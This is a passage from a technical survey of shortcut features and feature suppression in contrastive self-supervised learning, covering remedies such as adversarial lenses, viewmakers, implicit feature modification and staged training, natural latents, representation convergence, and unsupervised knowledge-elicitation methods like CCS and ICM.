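In the first test, the network had to tell which way up a CIFAR-10 image was. A linear probe on the encoder reached 81.8% accuracy with ordinary images. When the researchers added a small arrow to the corner of every image, accuracy fell to 17.8%, and the lens raised it to 76.8%. On ImageNet, with no planted shortcut, the lens improved probe accuracy by 1.8 to 3.7 points across four training tasks. Its edits also show what the encoder relied on. On the rotation task, the lens covered up logos and watermarks, and on Doersch and colleagues' position task,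 it mainly altered the colour fringes along sharp edges.

The lens had mixed results with SimCLR. SimCLR's probe accuracy on ImageNet was 68.9% without a lens and lower with one, no matter how faint its edits were. The lens mostly blurred the images and muted their colours, much as SimCLR's own augmentations do. When Minderer and colleagues removed those augmentations, the lens helped, but not enough to beat standard SimCLR. But across 19 other tasks, the lens raised SimCLR's average score after fine-tuning from 48.8 to 51.5, although the score on natural photographs fell slightly.

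Engineers can use a lens without identifying the shortcut first, but the pixel penalty limits what the lens can remove. Shifting the colour of a whole image incurs a large penalty, so the researchers still had to standardize colours by hand for the position task. Replacing a whole background would presumably incur a large penalty too. The lens has less than a sixth as many parameters as the encoder, but the encoder has to process both versions of each image, which doubles its computation.

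### Views that erase a feature some of the time

Removing a shortcut from only some of the photographs can be enough to make other features worth learning. Suppose the dog and cat photographs carry the 16-bit mark from the earlier example, and the software erases it from both views of every tenth photograph. An unmarked view then has about 102 unmarked negatives among its 1,024 candidates, and only other features can distinguish its partner from them. Telling dogs from cats now lowers the average loss by about 0.11 bits, compared with 0.008 bits when every photograph has a mark. The mark still identifies most of the marked photographs, so encoding it remains worthwhile too.

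In *Feature Dropout*, Alex Tamkin, Margalit Glasgow and colleagues tested the effect of removing a shortcut from some of the training data. They overlaid CIFAR-10 photographs with shapes, digits or letters and trained SimCLR on them, leaving out the overlay at varying rates. Leaving it out more often improved recognition of the photographed object, and at moderate rates a probe could still identify the overlay well. In this experiment, the researchers had to know what the shortcut was to remove it.

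They then tried a *viewmaker*, a network that makes views without that knowledge. It takes an image and random numbers, and outputs a change to the pixels, scaled to a fixed total size. Like the lens, it is trained to raise the loss while the encoder is trained to lower it. Its edits vary with the random numbers, so a feature it obscures in one view can survive in another. On the digit images it added stray strokes to the digits, and on the letter images it drew letter-like marks over the letters. The table gives probe accuracy.

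| Training images | Object, SimCLR's views | Object, viewmaker | Overlay, SimCLR's views | Overlay, viewmaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 alone | 86.2% | 84.5% | – | – |
| With shapes | 76.0% | 79.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| With digits | 58.8% | 69.3% | 86.7% | 94.3% |
| With letters | 74.8% | 71.9% | 94.1% | 96.9% |

The viewmaker helped most with digits and did slightly worse than SimCLR's views at recognizing objects behind letters. It never brought accuracy back to the level reached on photographs without overlays, perhaps partly because the overlays cover some of the object.

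Tamkin and colleagues also used CelebA, a collection of faces labelled with 40 attributes such as smiling or blond hair. The average F1 score was 0.509 with the viewmaker and 0.334 with SimCLR's views. F1 is high only when a classifier finds most true cases and raises few false alarms. The competing features occur naturally in these images, so the result is more realistic. But SimCLR's views distort colour, and some of the attributes are colours, so reduced feature suppression may not explain the whole gain. The method also requires training a second network against the encoder and choosing how large its edits may be.

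### Making the match harder inside the loss

Implicit feature modification, which Robinson and colleagues developed, works on representations instead of images. Let $v$ be the representation of a view, $v^+$ that of its partner and $v_j^-$ that of a negative, all of length 1. If InfoNCE gives the partner probability $p_+$ and the negative probability $p_j$, the gradients of the loss are

$$\nabla_{v_j^-}\ell=\frac{p_j}{\tau}\,v,\qquad \nabla_{v^+}\ell=-\frac{1-p_+}{\tau}\,v$$

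Both gradients lie along $v$, so the quickest way to make matching harder is to move the negatives towards $v$ and the partner away from it. If each can move by at most $\varepsilon$, the worst positions are $v_j^-+\varepsilon v$ and $v^+-\varepsilon v$. Since $v^\top v=1$, these moves add $\varepsilon$ to every negative's similarity and subtract $\varepsilon$ from the partner's. The partner's lead over each negative shrinks by $2\varepsilon$, and the loss becomes

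$$\ell_\varepsilon=\log\Big(1+e^{2\varepsilon/\tau}\sum_j e^{v^\top(v_j^--v^+)/\tau}\Big)$$

The network trains on the average of this loss and the ordinary one. Suppose again that the partner has similarity 0.9 and two negatives have similarities 0.5 and 0.1, at a temperature of 0.1. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the partner's probability falls from 98% to 88%, so the pull towards it rises from about 2% to 12% of its maximum, which delays saturation. The method takes two lines of code, adds no noticeable computation, and introduces only one setting, $\varepsilon$.

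On Trifeature, it improved the readout of colour, shape and texture together at all three temperatures tested, whereas changing the temperature had only improved one feature at the expense of another. The gains on real images were smaller. Accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet rose from 80.4% to 81.1% at the best setting. On lung scans, the share of variance explained rose from 0.566 to 0.615 for one measure of breathing capacity but barely changed for several other measures.

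The change multiplies the weight of every negative, relative to the partner, by $e^{2\varepsilon/\tau}$. An encoder can meet this stricter standard by using new features or by spreading its shortcut's values further apart, and the formula does not favour the new features.

### Training in stages

Robinson and colleagues proved that an encoder drops any feature that all its candidates share. In *Learning the Unlearned*, Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2024) use this effect deliberately. They train an encoder as usual and cluster its representations, which should group images by the feature the encoder mainly uses. They then train another encoder with negatives only from the view's own cluster, so that this feature no longer helps. Each later stage uses only negatives that shared a cluster with the view in every earlier stage. Joining the outputs of all the encoders preserves what the earlier ones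 learned.

They compared three stages of this training with plain SimCLR, implicit feature modification and viewmaker-style feature dropout. For one dataset, they added a handwritten digit to each CIFAR-10 photograph as a fourth channel. The table gives probe accuracy.

| Method | Trifeature shape | Trifeature texture | Smiling (CelebA) | CIFAR-10 object | Stacked digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
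| SimCLR | 81% | 99% | 75% | 29% | 98% |
| Implicit feature modification | 99% | 99% | 70% | 11% | 99% |
| Feature dropout | 75% | 73% | 89% | 78% | 86% |
| Three stages | 100% | 100% | 79% | 87% | 99% |

Implicit feature modification recovered shape on Trifeature but left performance on the CIFAR-10 object near chance. Feature dropout recovered the object but worsened performance on texture. Training in stages did best on every feature in the table except smiling, but it used three encoders and three times as much training as the other two remedies, so part of its advantage may come from the extra capacity.

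Each stage divides the data into smaller groups, which limits the number of stages. With $K$ clusters per stage, $N$ rounds of clustering produce up to $K^N$ groups, and each group needs enough images to fill a batch. ImageNet's 1.28 million images fill about 312 batches of 4,096, so five clusters per stage allow three rounds. A very informative shortcut could still be usable after these rounds. Five clusters can fix at most 2.3 bits of a random 16-bit mark, so after two rounds more than 11 bits would still vary within a group, enough to identify most partners among 1,024 candidates. The method succeeded with the stacked digits, perhaps because handwriting details are harder to use than such a mark.

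Zhang and colleagues also applied the method to CLIP, starting each stage from the original weights and training the last six blocks of the image encoder on about 12 million captioned images. They tested it on MMVP, a benchmark of image pairs that CLIP represents as similar despite visible differences. The larger model's average score rose from 20.0% to 32.6%, while its image encoder grew by 75%. Its orientation score fell from 26.7% to 6.7%, but scores change in steps of 6.7 points, so the drop probably reflects only three test items. Some of the improvement may come from the extra training, which the original CLIP did not receive.

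### Predicting the input as well as the partner

A network that has to reconstruct its input can't ignore everything except the shortcut. Li and colleagues, whose analysis of stationary points treated suppression as a failure of optimization, added such a task to contrastive training. Their predictive contrastive learning hides patches of an image, encodes what remains and trains a decoder to fill in the missing pixels. The same encoder also trains on a contrastive loss, and the total is

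$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}}+10\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}}$$

One approach is to train first on prediction alone and then on prediction and the contrastive loss together. If the encoder has dropped a feature, the contrastive loss may provide almost no gradient, but the decoder's errors still provide one.

On Colorful Moving-MNIST, where the model had learned background features at the expense of digit features, this raised digit accuracy from 15.7% to 88.3% and lowered background accuracy only from 48.5% to 46.5%. On real photographs, the benefit depended on the augmentations. The table gives probe accuracy on ImageNet for the combined method, MoCo (the momentum-contrast method it builds on), SimCLR, and inpainting (filling in patches without a contrastive loss).

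| Training | All augmentations | Cropping only |
|---|---|---|
| Inpainting alone | 43.7% | 42.7% |
| SimCLR | 67.9% | 40.3% |
| MoCo | 71.1% | 59.0% |
| MoCo with inpainting | 71.0% | 64.1% |

When cropping was the only augmentation, prediction recovered about 5 of the 12 points MoCo had lost, but it added nothing when the augmentations were well chosen. This suggests that the method is most useful for data such as medical scans or sensor readings, for which nobody has yet found good augmentations. Engineers don't need to know what the shortcut is to use the method. They discard the decoder after training, so the encoder takes no more compute to run.

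Inpainting alone hardly depended on the augmentations, much as Wang, Wang and colleagues' colour patches had little effect on their masked autoencoder. But inpainting's best accuracy was 27 points below MoCo's. The inpainting method used is older than masked autoencoders, so the gap does not show the best that reconstruction can do.

Reconstruction also uses capacity on irrelevant detail, because a squared error over pixels weights every pixel equally. In the moving-digit videos, the digit's square covers 19% of the frame, so most of the error usually comes from the background. A small but important object may contribute less to the loss than the exact texture of the grass around it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method can preserve information irrelevant to later tasks. Texture can also become a shortcut for reconstruction, as Fu and colleagues argued.

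*Latent target decoding* avoids some of this waste when the input is a caption. A decoder predicts the vector that Sentence-BERT, an existing language model, assigns to the whole caption, instead of reconstructing each word. Engineers can either add the prediction error to the contrastive loss or require it to stay below a set limit. Bleeker and colleagues tested this method and implicit feature modification on their images and captions with matching numbers. The table gives retrieval scores out of 600 on test images without numbers.

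| Collection and model | Trained without numbers | With numbers, no remedy | With numbers, implicit feature modification | With numbers, latent target decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr30k, CLIP | 543.5 | 436.2 | 495.2 | 463.6 |
| Flickr30k, VSE++ | 409.0 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 274.6 |
| MS-COCO, CLIP | 447.5 | 149.4 | 235.5 | 223.4 |
| MS-COCO, VSE++ | 363.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 71.3 |

Neither remedy fully restored performance. Implicit feature modification helped CLIP, which already represented the pictures' content, but not VSE++, which had to learn that content from scratch. Its stricter margin seems to be better at protecting existing features than at creating new ones. Latent target decoding helped in every case, probably because the caption encoder had to represent the words whether or not they improved the match. It placed no such requirement on the image encoder, which may be why performance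 did not fully recover.

### Keeping what only one view contains

All these methods aim to preserve features that the views share. Other work tries to keep useful information found in only one view, which matters most when the views are different kinds of data, such as images and text. Ordinary contrastive training assumes *multi-view redundancy*, meaning that the shared information is enough for the later task.

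*Factorized Contrastive Learning* (2023) introduced FactorCL, which gives each input $X_1$ and $X_2$ one representation for shared information and another for information unique to it. For the shared part, it estimates

$$I(X_1;X_2)-I(X_1;X_2\mid X_1',X_2')$$

where $X_1'$ and $X_2'$ are augmented copies. The first term counts everything the inputs share, and the second subtracts whatever the copies no longer reveal. For the unique part, FactorCL rewards agreement between an input and its own augmented copy and penalizes overlap with the other input. It can therefore discard a shared shortcut, but only if the augmentations destroy it. A watermark that survives them counts as relevant.

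A task may also depend on a combination of the two inputs. *Partial information decomposition* divides the information that two inputs provide about a label $Y$ into four parts:

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y)=R+U_1+U_2+S$$

Redundancy $R$ is available from either input, each $U_i$ is unique to one input, and synergy $S$ is available only from both together. If $Y$ records whether two fair coins landed the same way, either coin alone gives no information about $Y$, but both together give 1 bit, all of it synergy. *What to align in multimodal contrastive learning?* (2024) proves that, under multi-view redundancy, matching one kind of data with another captures only $R$. It introduces CoMM, which is designed to capture all four parts. CoMM combines both inputs into a joint representation and matches augmented versions of the combination.

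Researchers test these methods on pairs of Trifeature images that have the same shape but independent textures. For redundancy, the probe identifies the shape. For uniqueness, it identifies one image's texture. The synergy test is a yes-or-no question about whether the texture of one image and the colour of the other form one of a set of chosen pairs, so guessing gives about 50%. *InfMasking* (2025) lists these scores:

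| Feature tested | Matching across and within inputs | FactorCL | CoMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Texture | 86.9% | 62.5% | 86.8% |
| Texture–colour pairing | 50.0% | 46.5% | 71.4% |

Of the three methods, only CoMM captured the pairing, but on texture it did no better than matching across and within inputs, a simpler method that adds ordinary contrastive training on each input separately. Later methods improve on CoMM in the same test. *InfMasking* hides large parts of each input before combining them, which raised accuracy on the pairing to 77.0%, according to the survey *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026). *HRIL* (2026), which models interactions between inputs with higher-order tensors, reports beating CoMM by 5.8 points on texture and 10.9 on the pairing.

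The main weakness of these methods is their reliance on augmentations. *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) criticizes FactorCL's augmentation assumptions as restrictive. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* notes that CoMM's guarantee requires label-preserving augmentations, a sufficiently expressive encoder, and training that reaches the optimum. The paper that introduced CoMM gives the example of a photograph captioned "a yellow flower". Changing the photograph's colours prevents the model from using yellow to match the photograph to its caption, and encourages it to use other features, such as the flower's shape. But this also destroys information that a task about colour would need.

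### Removing units from a trained encoder

Editing a finished encoder takes much less compute than retraining it. Kauffmann and colleagues removed five text-responsive channels from CLIP, which nearly eliminated the harm from misleading truck logos. But engineers must first find the shortcut and decide that they don't need it.

Kauffmann and colleagues used the same approach on D2Neighbors, the factory detector that had relied on pixel-level noise, blurring every image beforehand to remove the finest detail. Without the blur, switching to the better shrinking method had lowered the F1 score from 0.92 to 0.80. With the blur, the score fell only from 0.94 to 0.93. Blurring also made PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector, more robust, raising its score after the switch from 0.85 to 0.96.

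These results cover tasks in which the removed information was mostly harmful. The truck experiment did not measure how well the edited CLIP read signs or product labels, which would show any harm from the edit more directly. The blur improved the average over the five product categories tested, but it could hide a hairline scratch. Venkataramanan and colleagues removed positional information from DINOv2, and their full procedure improved patch labelling but slightly lowered accuracy on whole images, which gives some idea of the possible trade-off. These edits also can't restore a feature that the encoder never learned.

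### Telling a shortcut from an intended feature

Suppose two teams train encoders on the same unlabelled photographs with the same software and random numbers. One team wants to recognize animals, and the other wants to trace watermarks. Their encoders will be identical, so a method that uses only the photographs can't remove the watermark for the first team and the animal for the second, and can at best keep both features for both teams.

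Such a method might still work in practice if unwanted features had something in common, such as being easy to learn. The lens experiments suggest that ease of learning is not a reliable sign of an unwanted feature. On the rotation task, even when changes to the image were penalized most heavily, the lens altered dogs' eyes and noses, which are useful for recognizing dogs. Minderer and colleagues concluded that nobody can know in advance whether an easy feature is unwanted, so they combined representations made with and without the lens.

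Some methods that seem to need no outside information use it indirectly. Minderer and colleagues trained lenses with five values of $\lambda$ and reported the one with the best accuracy on labelled images. Bleeker and colleagues chose their settings by retrieval performance on a validation set. Latent target decoding uses Sentence-BERT to determine what matters in a caption. *SynCo* (2026) points out that CoMM is trained without the later task, so it has to assume augmentations that preserve everything relevant to that task. *Towards Comprehensive Information-theoretic Multi-view Learning* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses class labels openly. Its method keeps both shared and unique information and compresses each part according to how well it predicts the labels.

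## Whether shared information matches human concepts

Photographs alone don't determine whether a method's designers wanted it to represent the dog or the watermark, but there is evidence of the dog in many more places. Another agency's photograph of the same dog, a recording of its bark and a vet's notes would all indicate a dog, but none would contain the first agency's watermark. People who have observed different parts of the world need words that mean the same thing to all of them, so they may mostly name things that anyone can recognize from many separate places. If so, a network trained on enough separate views might learn human concepts without anyone specifying them.

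### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn part of this argument into a theorem. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each explains the observations with a hidden variable, or *latent*, and the two latents may be quite different. They ask when Alice can be certain that Bob's latent determines hers, whichever latent he uses.

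A latent $\Lambda$ satisfies *mediation* if it accounts for everything the observations have in common, so that they are independent given $\Lambda$:

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)$$

It satisfies *redundancy* if either observation alone is enough to determine it:

$$H(\Lambda\mid X_1)=H(\Lambda\mid X_2)=0$$

A *natural latent* satisfies both conditions, at least approximately. One example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Measuring any sizeable chunk of the gas reveals the temperature, and the detailed states of two distant chunks are independent given the temperature.

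The main theorem states that a mediating latent determines every redundant latent. Suppose $\Lambda$ mediates and $\Lambda'$ is redundant, so an observer could work out $\Lambda'$ from $X_1$ alone or from $X_2$ alone. The two results are independent given $\Lambda$, but they are also always equal, which is possible only if $\Lambda$ determines the result. A natural latent is therefore a function of every mediating latent, which gives Alice her guarantee. No other latent gives it, because Bob could use $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent, and Alice's would then have to be computable from $X_1$ alone and from $X_2$ alone.

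Tian and colleagues' *sufficient* encoder satisfies the same mediation condition, because an encoder preserves all the information one view carries about the other exactly when the views are independent given its output. An exact natural latent contains only the shared information, and all of it, so its entropy equals the mutual information between the observations. For two crops of a photograph in the dog and cat collection, the natural latent is the animal and the watermark together, a total of 3 bits. The animal alone is redundant but does not mediate, because the crops also share the watermark. As in the content–style theorem, the two features have the same mathematical status. There is also no guarantee about a network that has suppressed the dog, because the watermark alone does not mediate either.

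The conditions rarely hold exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell bound the error. If $\Lambda$ mediates to within $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ bits and $\Lambda'$ is redundant to within $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits, then knowing $\Lambda$ leaves at most $\epsilon_{\text{med}}+2\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits of uncertainty about $\Lambda'$. In the earlier example with very tight crops, two crops appeared to show the same animal only 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, one crop leaves about 0.3 bits of uncertainty about the animal. The bound is then 0.6 bits, which is weak for a feature that carries 1 bit. Grouping observations tightens the bound. Five tight crops treated as a single observation leave about 0.008 bits of uncertainty about the animal.

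### The number and independence of views

The two views could be different photographs of the same animal instead of two crops of one photograph. If each photograph comes from an independently chosen agency, the watermark on one is independent of the watermark on the other, and the animal alone is the natural latent. With four equally common watermarks, the probability that five such photographs all have the same one is 1 in 256. But if a single agency took every photograph of a given animal, a thousand photographs would share that agency's watermark as reliably as two crops do.

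Making the views partly independent reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If both photographs come from the same agency in half the pairs and from independently chosen agencies in the other half, the watermark still contributes about 0.45 bits to the mutual information between two photographs. No exact natural latent exists, because the animal doesn't account for the correlation between the watermarks and one photograph's watermark doesn't determine the other's. Contrastive training would still reward an encoder for representing the watermark.

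The experiments described earlier suggest that the independence of the views matters more than their number. Longer videos did not help when the background stayed fixed, whereas pairing tissue images from different scanners made pathology models more robust. Adding another type of data, such as text, helps only if the shortcut is absent from it. A caption is unlikely to mention a photo agency's watermark, but it may well include the company name painted on a truck.

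Some artifacts would be shared across many views that seem separate. Many carton photographs in ImageNet contain the same kind of Chinese text, so collecting more photographs from similar websites would not separate the text from the carton. Snow is harder to separate from polar bears, because it accompanies them in films and written descriptions as well as in photographs. Photographs from zoos would help, but snow is also a human concept, and its presence in many views can't show which concept a particular task needs. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who share natural latents must still work out which words refer to which latents.

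Their theorem also requires Alice and Bob to agree on how to divide the world into observations and on what they expect to observe. In contrastive training, engineers make the division when they choose the views, and a network's training images may differ greatly from a person's experience. Some useful concepts aren't redundant. If a tumour is visible in only one of several scans, no one can recover it from each scan separately.

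### Convergence between models

If the world's structure strongly favours some concepts, networks trained on different data should come to represent the world in similar ways. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They argue that few representations can serve many tasks at once, that larger networks are better at finding them, and that simplicity bias, the tendency to learn simple solutions, narrows the choice further. But simplicity bias could also lead networks to the same shortcut, and they acknowledge that systems built for a narrow purpose may rely on shortcuts.

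The formal argument concerns contrastive training in an idealized world of discrete events, where every sensor records each event without losing information. A contrastive learner treats observations made close together in time as positive pairs. At its optimum, the dot product of two observations' representations equals, up to a constant, the observations' *pointwise mutual information*, the logarithm whose average is the mutual information. Lossless sensors don't change the probabilities, so a network trained on images and one trained on text would learn the same similarities between events.

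Mutual information reflects shared watermarks as well as shared animals. Real captions are also lossy because they omit most of what a photograph shows. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this loss, and found that more detailed captions made the representations of language and vision models more similar.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared vision and language models using captioned images from Wikipedia. It measured how many of an image's nearest neighbours in the vision model match its caption's nearest neighbours in the language model. If 3 of 10 match, the overlap is 0.3. Language models that were better at predicting text overlapped more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1. The paper left open whether the shortfall is noise or a real difference. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more alike.

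*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some similarity measures increase with network size even when the representations are unrelated. Suppose two networks with $d_x$ and $d_y$ output dimensions are compared on $n$ examples. If their outputs are independent, with uncorrelated dimensions of unit variance, the squared entries of their cross-covariance matrix still add up to $d_xd_y/(n-1)$ on average. Wider networks therefore look more alike on measures built from this matrix. Deeper networks also look more alike, because researchers often compare every pair of layers and report the best match, which for networks with 24 and 32 layers is the best of 768 comparisons.

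Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling which items correspond across the two networks and recalculating the score, repeating any search for the best layers. They count only similarity that exceeds what shuffling usually produces. After this correction, most of the convergence in measures of overall geometry disappeared. The networks still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the items were. Chance has little effect on the neighbour score, since the expected overlap between unrelated networks is only about 0.01 for 10 neighbours among 1,024 items.

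The size of the test set also affects the neighbour score. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), Koepke and colleagues found in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) that the overlap between vision and language models falls sharply on larger test sets if the number of neighbours stays fixed, but remains stable if that number grows in proportion to the test set. The 10 nearest items are the closest 1% of a thousand photographs but the closest 0.001% of a million. One explanation is that the models agree on broad groups, such as dogs, but not on finer distinctions within them.

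Poor captions account for some of the disagreement. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) explains that the peculiarities of a single caption act as noise and lower the measured similarity. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) found that newer, more capable models still align better across images and text if the captions are clean and informative. Separately trained vision and language models can even align more closely than models trained to match images with text, but they remain much less alike than two vision models or two language models.

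Architecture also makes networks alike before training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models using centered kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure of similarity in overall geometry. The similarity was 0.864 between randomly initialized models and 0.612 between trained ones, so training made the models less alike.

Agreement between models is also weak evidence against a shortcut, because models trained on similar data can learn the same one, as two CLIP models did with the text on cartons. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) treats the evidence for convergence as overwhelming but notes that researchers don't agree on what the models are converging towards. To find out whether the models are converging towards something like human concepts, researchers have to compare them with people.

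### Human similarity judgments

Huh and colleagues compared representations of colour with human perception. They built one representation from how often colours occur near each other in CIFAR-10 photographs and took others from language models. Both kinds arranged the colours roughly as CIELAB does, a standard map of how people perceive colour differences. Shared statistics can therefore recover something close to human perception, but a human-like feature can still be a shortcut, as colour seemed to be for SimCLR.

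Researchers often use an odd-one-out test to compare a network's representations of objects with human judgments. A person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the others. For the network, researchers find the two pictures with the most similar representations and count the third as the odd one out. Suppose a dog and a cat carry the same watermark, and another dog carries a different one. Most people would pick the cat, but the second dog would be the odd one out for an encoder whose representations depend mostly on the watermark.

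Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues compared neural networks' representations with human judgments in *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022). The training data and objective affected agreement much more than network size and architecture, which had almost no effect. The networks represented concepts such as food and animals well but did worse on others, such as royal and sports-related objects. The researchers then used one set of human judgments to learn a linear transformation of the representations, which substantially improved agreement on other sets. Because a linear transformation can only reweight and combine information that is already in a representation, the networks had kept much of the information that people use but weighted it differently than people do.

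Muttenthaler and colleagues later used human judgments to change the networks themselves. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), they trained a teacher model to imitate people's choices, then fine-tuned pretrained vision models to adopt the teacher's structure. The fine-tuned models agreed better with people at several levels of abstraction and generalized better to unfamiliar kinds of images. The gain came from human data, which suggests that pretraining alone had not given concepts the importance that people give them. Even close agreement with people would not rule out a shortcut unless the test included pictures that separated the shortcut from the object, as in the example with two dogs and a cat.

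### Contrast-consistent search

Truth is a more abstract test of whether a model's most prominent features match human concepts. A language model probably represents whether statements are true, because this helps it predict text, but it also learns to repeat common mistakes. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) tried to find the representation of truth without labels, using the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

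Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), writes each question twice, for example as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A language model processes both versions, and the researchers record its internal activations. They subtract the average "yes" activation from every "yes" version and the average "no" activation from every "no" version, which removes most of the difference due to the answer words themselves. A linear probe then assigns each version a probability of being true, $p^+$ for "yes" and $p^-$ for "no". Training minimizes the average of

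$$\left[p^+-(1-p^-)\right]^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1. The second penalizes a probe for giving both versions a probability of 0.5. If $p^+=0.9$ and $p^-=0.2$, the terms are 0.01 and 0.04. If both probabilities are 0.5, the terms are 0 and 0.25.

Averaged over five language models and ten datasets, CCS reached 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers, corrected for any bias towards one answer, were 67.2% accurate, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, one model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS sorts answers into two groups without determining which group is true, so the researchers reported whichever assignment was more accurate.

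The two versions of a question are like two views of one item, and subtracting the averages is like an augmentation that removes a known shortcut. Other features of the question remain in both versions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that a probe based on any yes-or-no feature of the questions can achieve the lowest possible CCS loss. Let $h$ be 1 if a question mentions an animal and 0 if it does not. A probe with $p^+=h$ and $p^-=1-h$ makes both terms of the loss zero, whether or not the answers are true. A linear probe could express this rule only if the activations encoded the combination of the feature and the answer, and the theorem does not show that they do.

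Probes have found such features in experiments. Farquhar and colleagues added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews, then asked Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, whether each review was positive or negative. The probes' accuracy at classifying the reviews fell to chance. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, instead identified the added word perfectly. Principal component analysis (PCA) and k-means clustering, two standard methods that don't use the consistency loss, also mostly found the added word.

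More realistic features had similar effects. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another experiment's prompt, Alice gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted her wrong answers on that topic, although PCA and k-means still scored well. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes in the first Alice experiment may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice. They still expect methods with stricter consistency rules to have the same problem, because language models can represent other people's beliefs, which may be as consistent as knowledge.

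These failures differ from *feature suppression* because the activations still contained the reviews' sentiment, though less prominently than the added word. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) observes that CCS removes the most prominent difference between the two versions and treats the next one as knowledge. The paper's method groups the activations into clusters and subtracts averages within each cluster, which reduces the influence of a prominent feature that defines the clusters. This resembles Zhang and colleagues' training in stages, which drew negatives from within clusters.

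### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, also require consistency between different questions. Their method, *internal coherence maximization* (ICM), searches for a set of labels that a pretrained language model can predict from one another. For examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, forming the dataset $D$, it aims to maximize

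$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i\log P\big(y_i\mid x_i,\ D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big)-\mathcal{I}(D)$$

The sum measures how well the model predicts each label when its prompt contains all the other labelled examples. $\mathcal{I}(D)$ counts logical contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same maths problem as correct, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts.

In Wen and colleagues' example, if the labels mark "honesty is more harmless than lying" as true, the model can predict that "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests" is also true. The search usually starts with eight randomly labelled examples, then adds or revises one label at a time and repairs contradictions. It keeps every change that raises the score and occasionally one that lowers it. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the final labels.

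The table gives accuracy with Llama 3 models. The tasks were judging solutions to maths problems (GSM8K), judging answers to questions that invite misconceptions (TruthfulQA), choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies (Alpaca), and identifying which of two blog posts a man wrote.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Crowdsourced labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.0% | 77.0% | – | 78.1% |
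| TruthfulQA | 63.0% | 90.9% | – | 92.0% |
| Alpaca | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% | – |
| Blog authors | – | 79.7% | – | 80.5% |

ICM nearly matched training on correct labels and beat training on crowdsourced ones. People were right only 60% of the time on the blog task, so the method could recover an ability that exceeded theirs. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant did as well as one trained with production-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and coding.

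ICM works only if the intended concept is already prominent in the model. The researchers tested this with a deliberately arbitrary task, in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, since nothing in the unlabelled poems indicated this preference. The researchers also say the pretraining data may have included some of the test material, but think this is unlikely to explain the results. People would still need to check that the model interprets a concept as intended.

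ICM can also select labels for a more prominent concept when the model does represent truth. Suppose the model can predict each label with 90% probability if the labels follow truth, and with 95% probability if they follow political leaning. Over 100 examples, the total log-probability is −15.2 bits for truth and −7.4 bits for political leaning, so ICM would select the political labels if neither set contained contradictions. With 1,000 examples, the gap grows from about 8 bits to about 78. Adding examples therefore helps only if labels for the intended concept are already easier to predict than labels for the competing one.

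*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theory of this dependence. It treats a set of labels as coherent if it takes few bits to describe using the pretrained model, and proves that self-improvement works when the model already approximates the process that generated the data well. The search uses no labels, but pretraining has already determined which concepts are simple to describe.

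CCS and ICM use consistency objectives related to multi-view training, but they search for a concept in a language model that has already been trained, whereas contrastive training shapes the encoder. Their objectives also aren't bounds on mutual information. ICM is still prone to a form of *collapse*, because giving every example the same label makes the labels easy to predict. Its logical rules help prevent this, much as negatives do in SimCLR. Without the rules, ICM did only moderately worse on TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca it almost always gave every example the same label.

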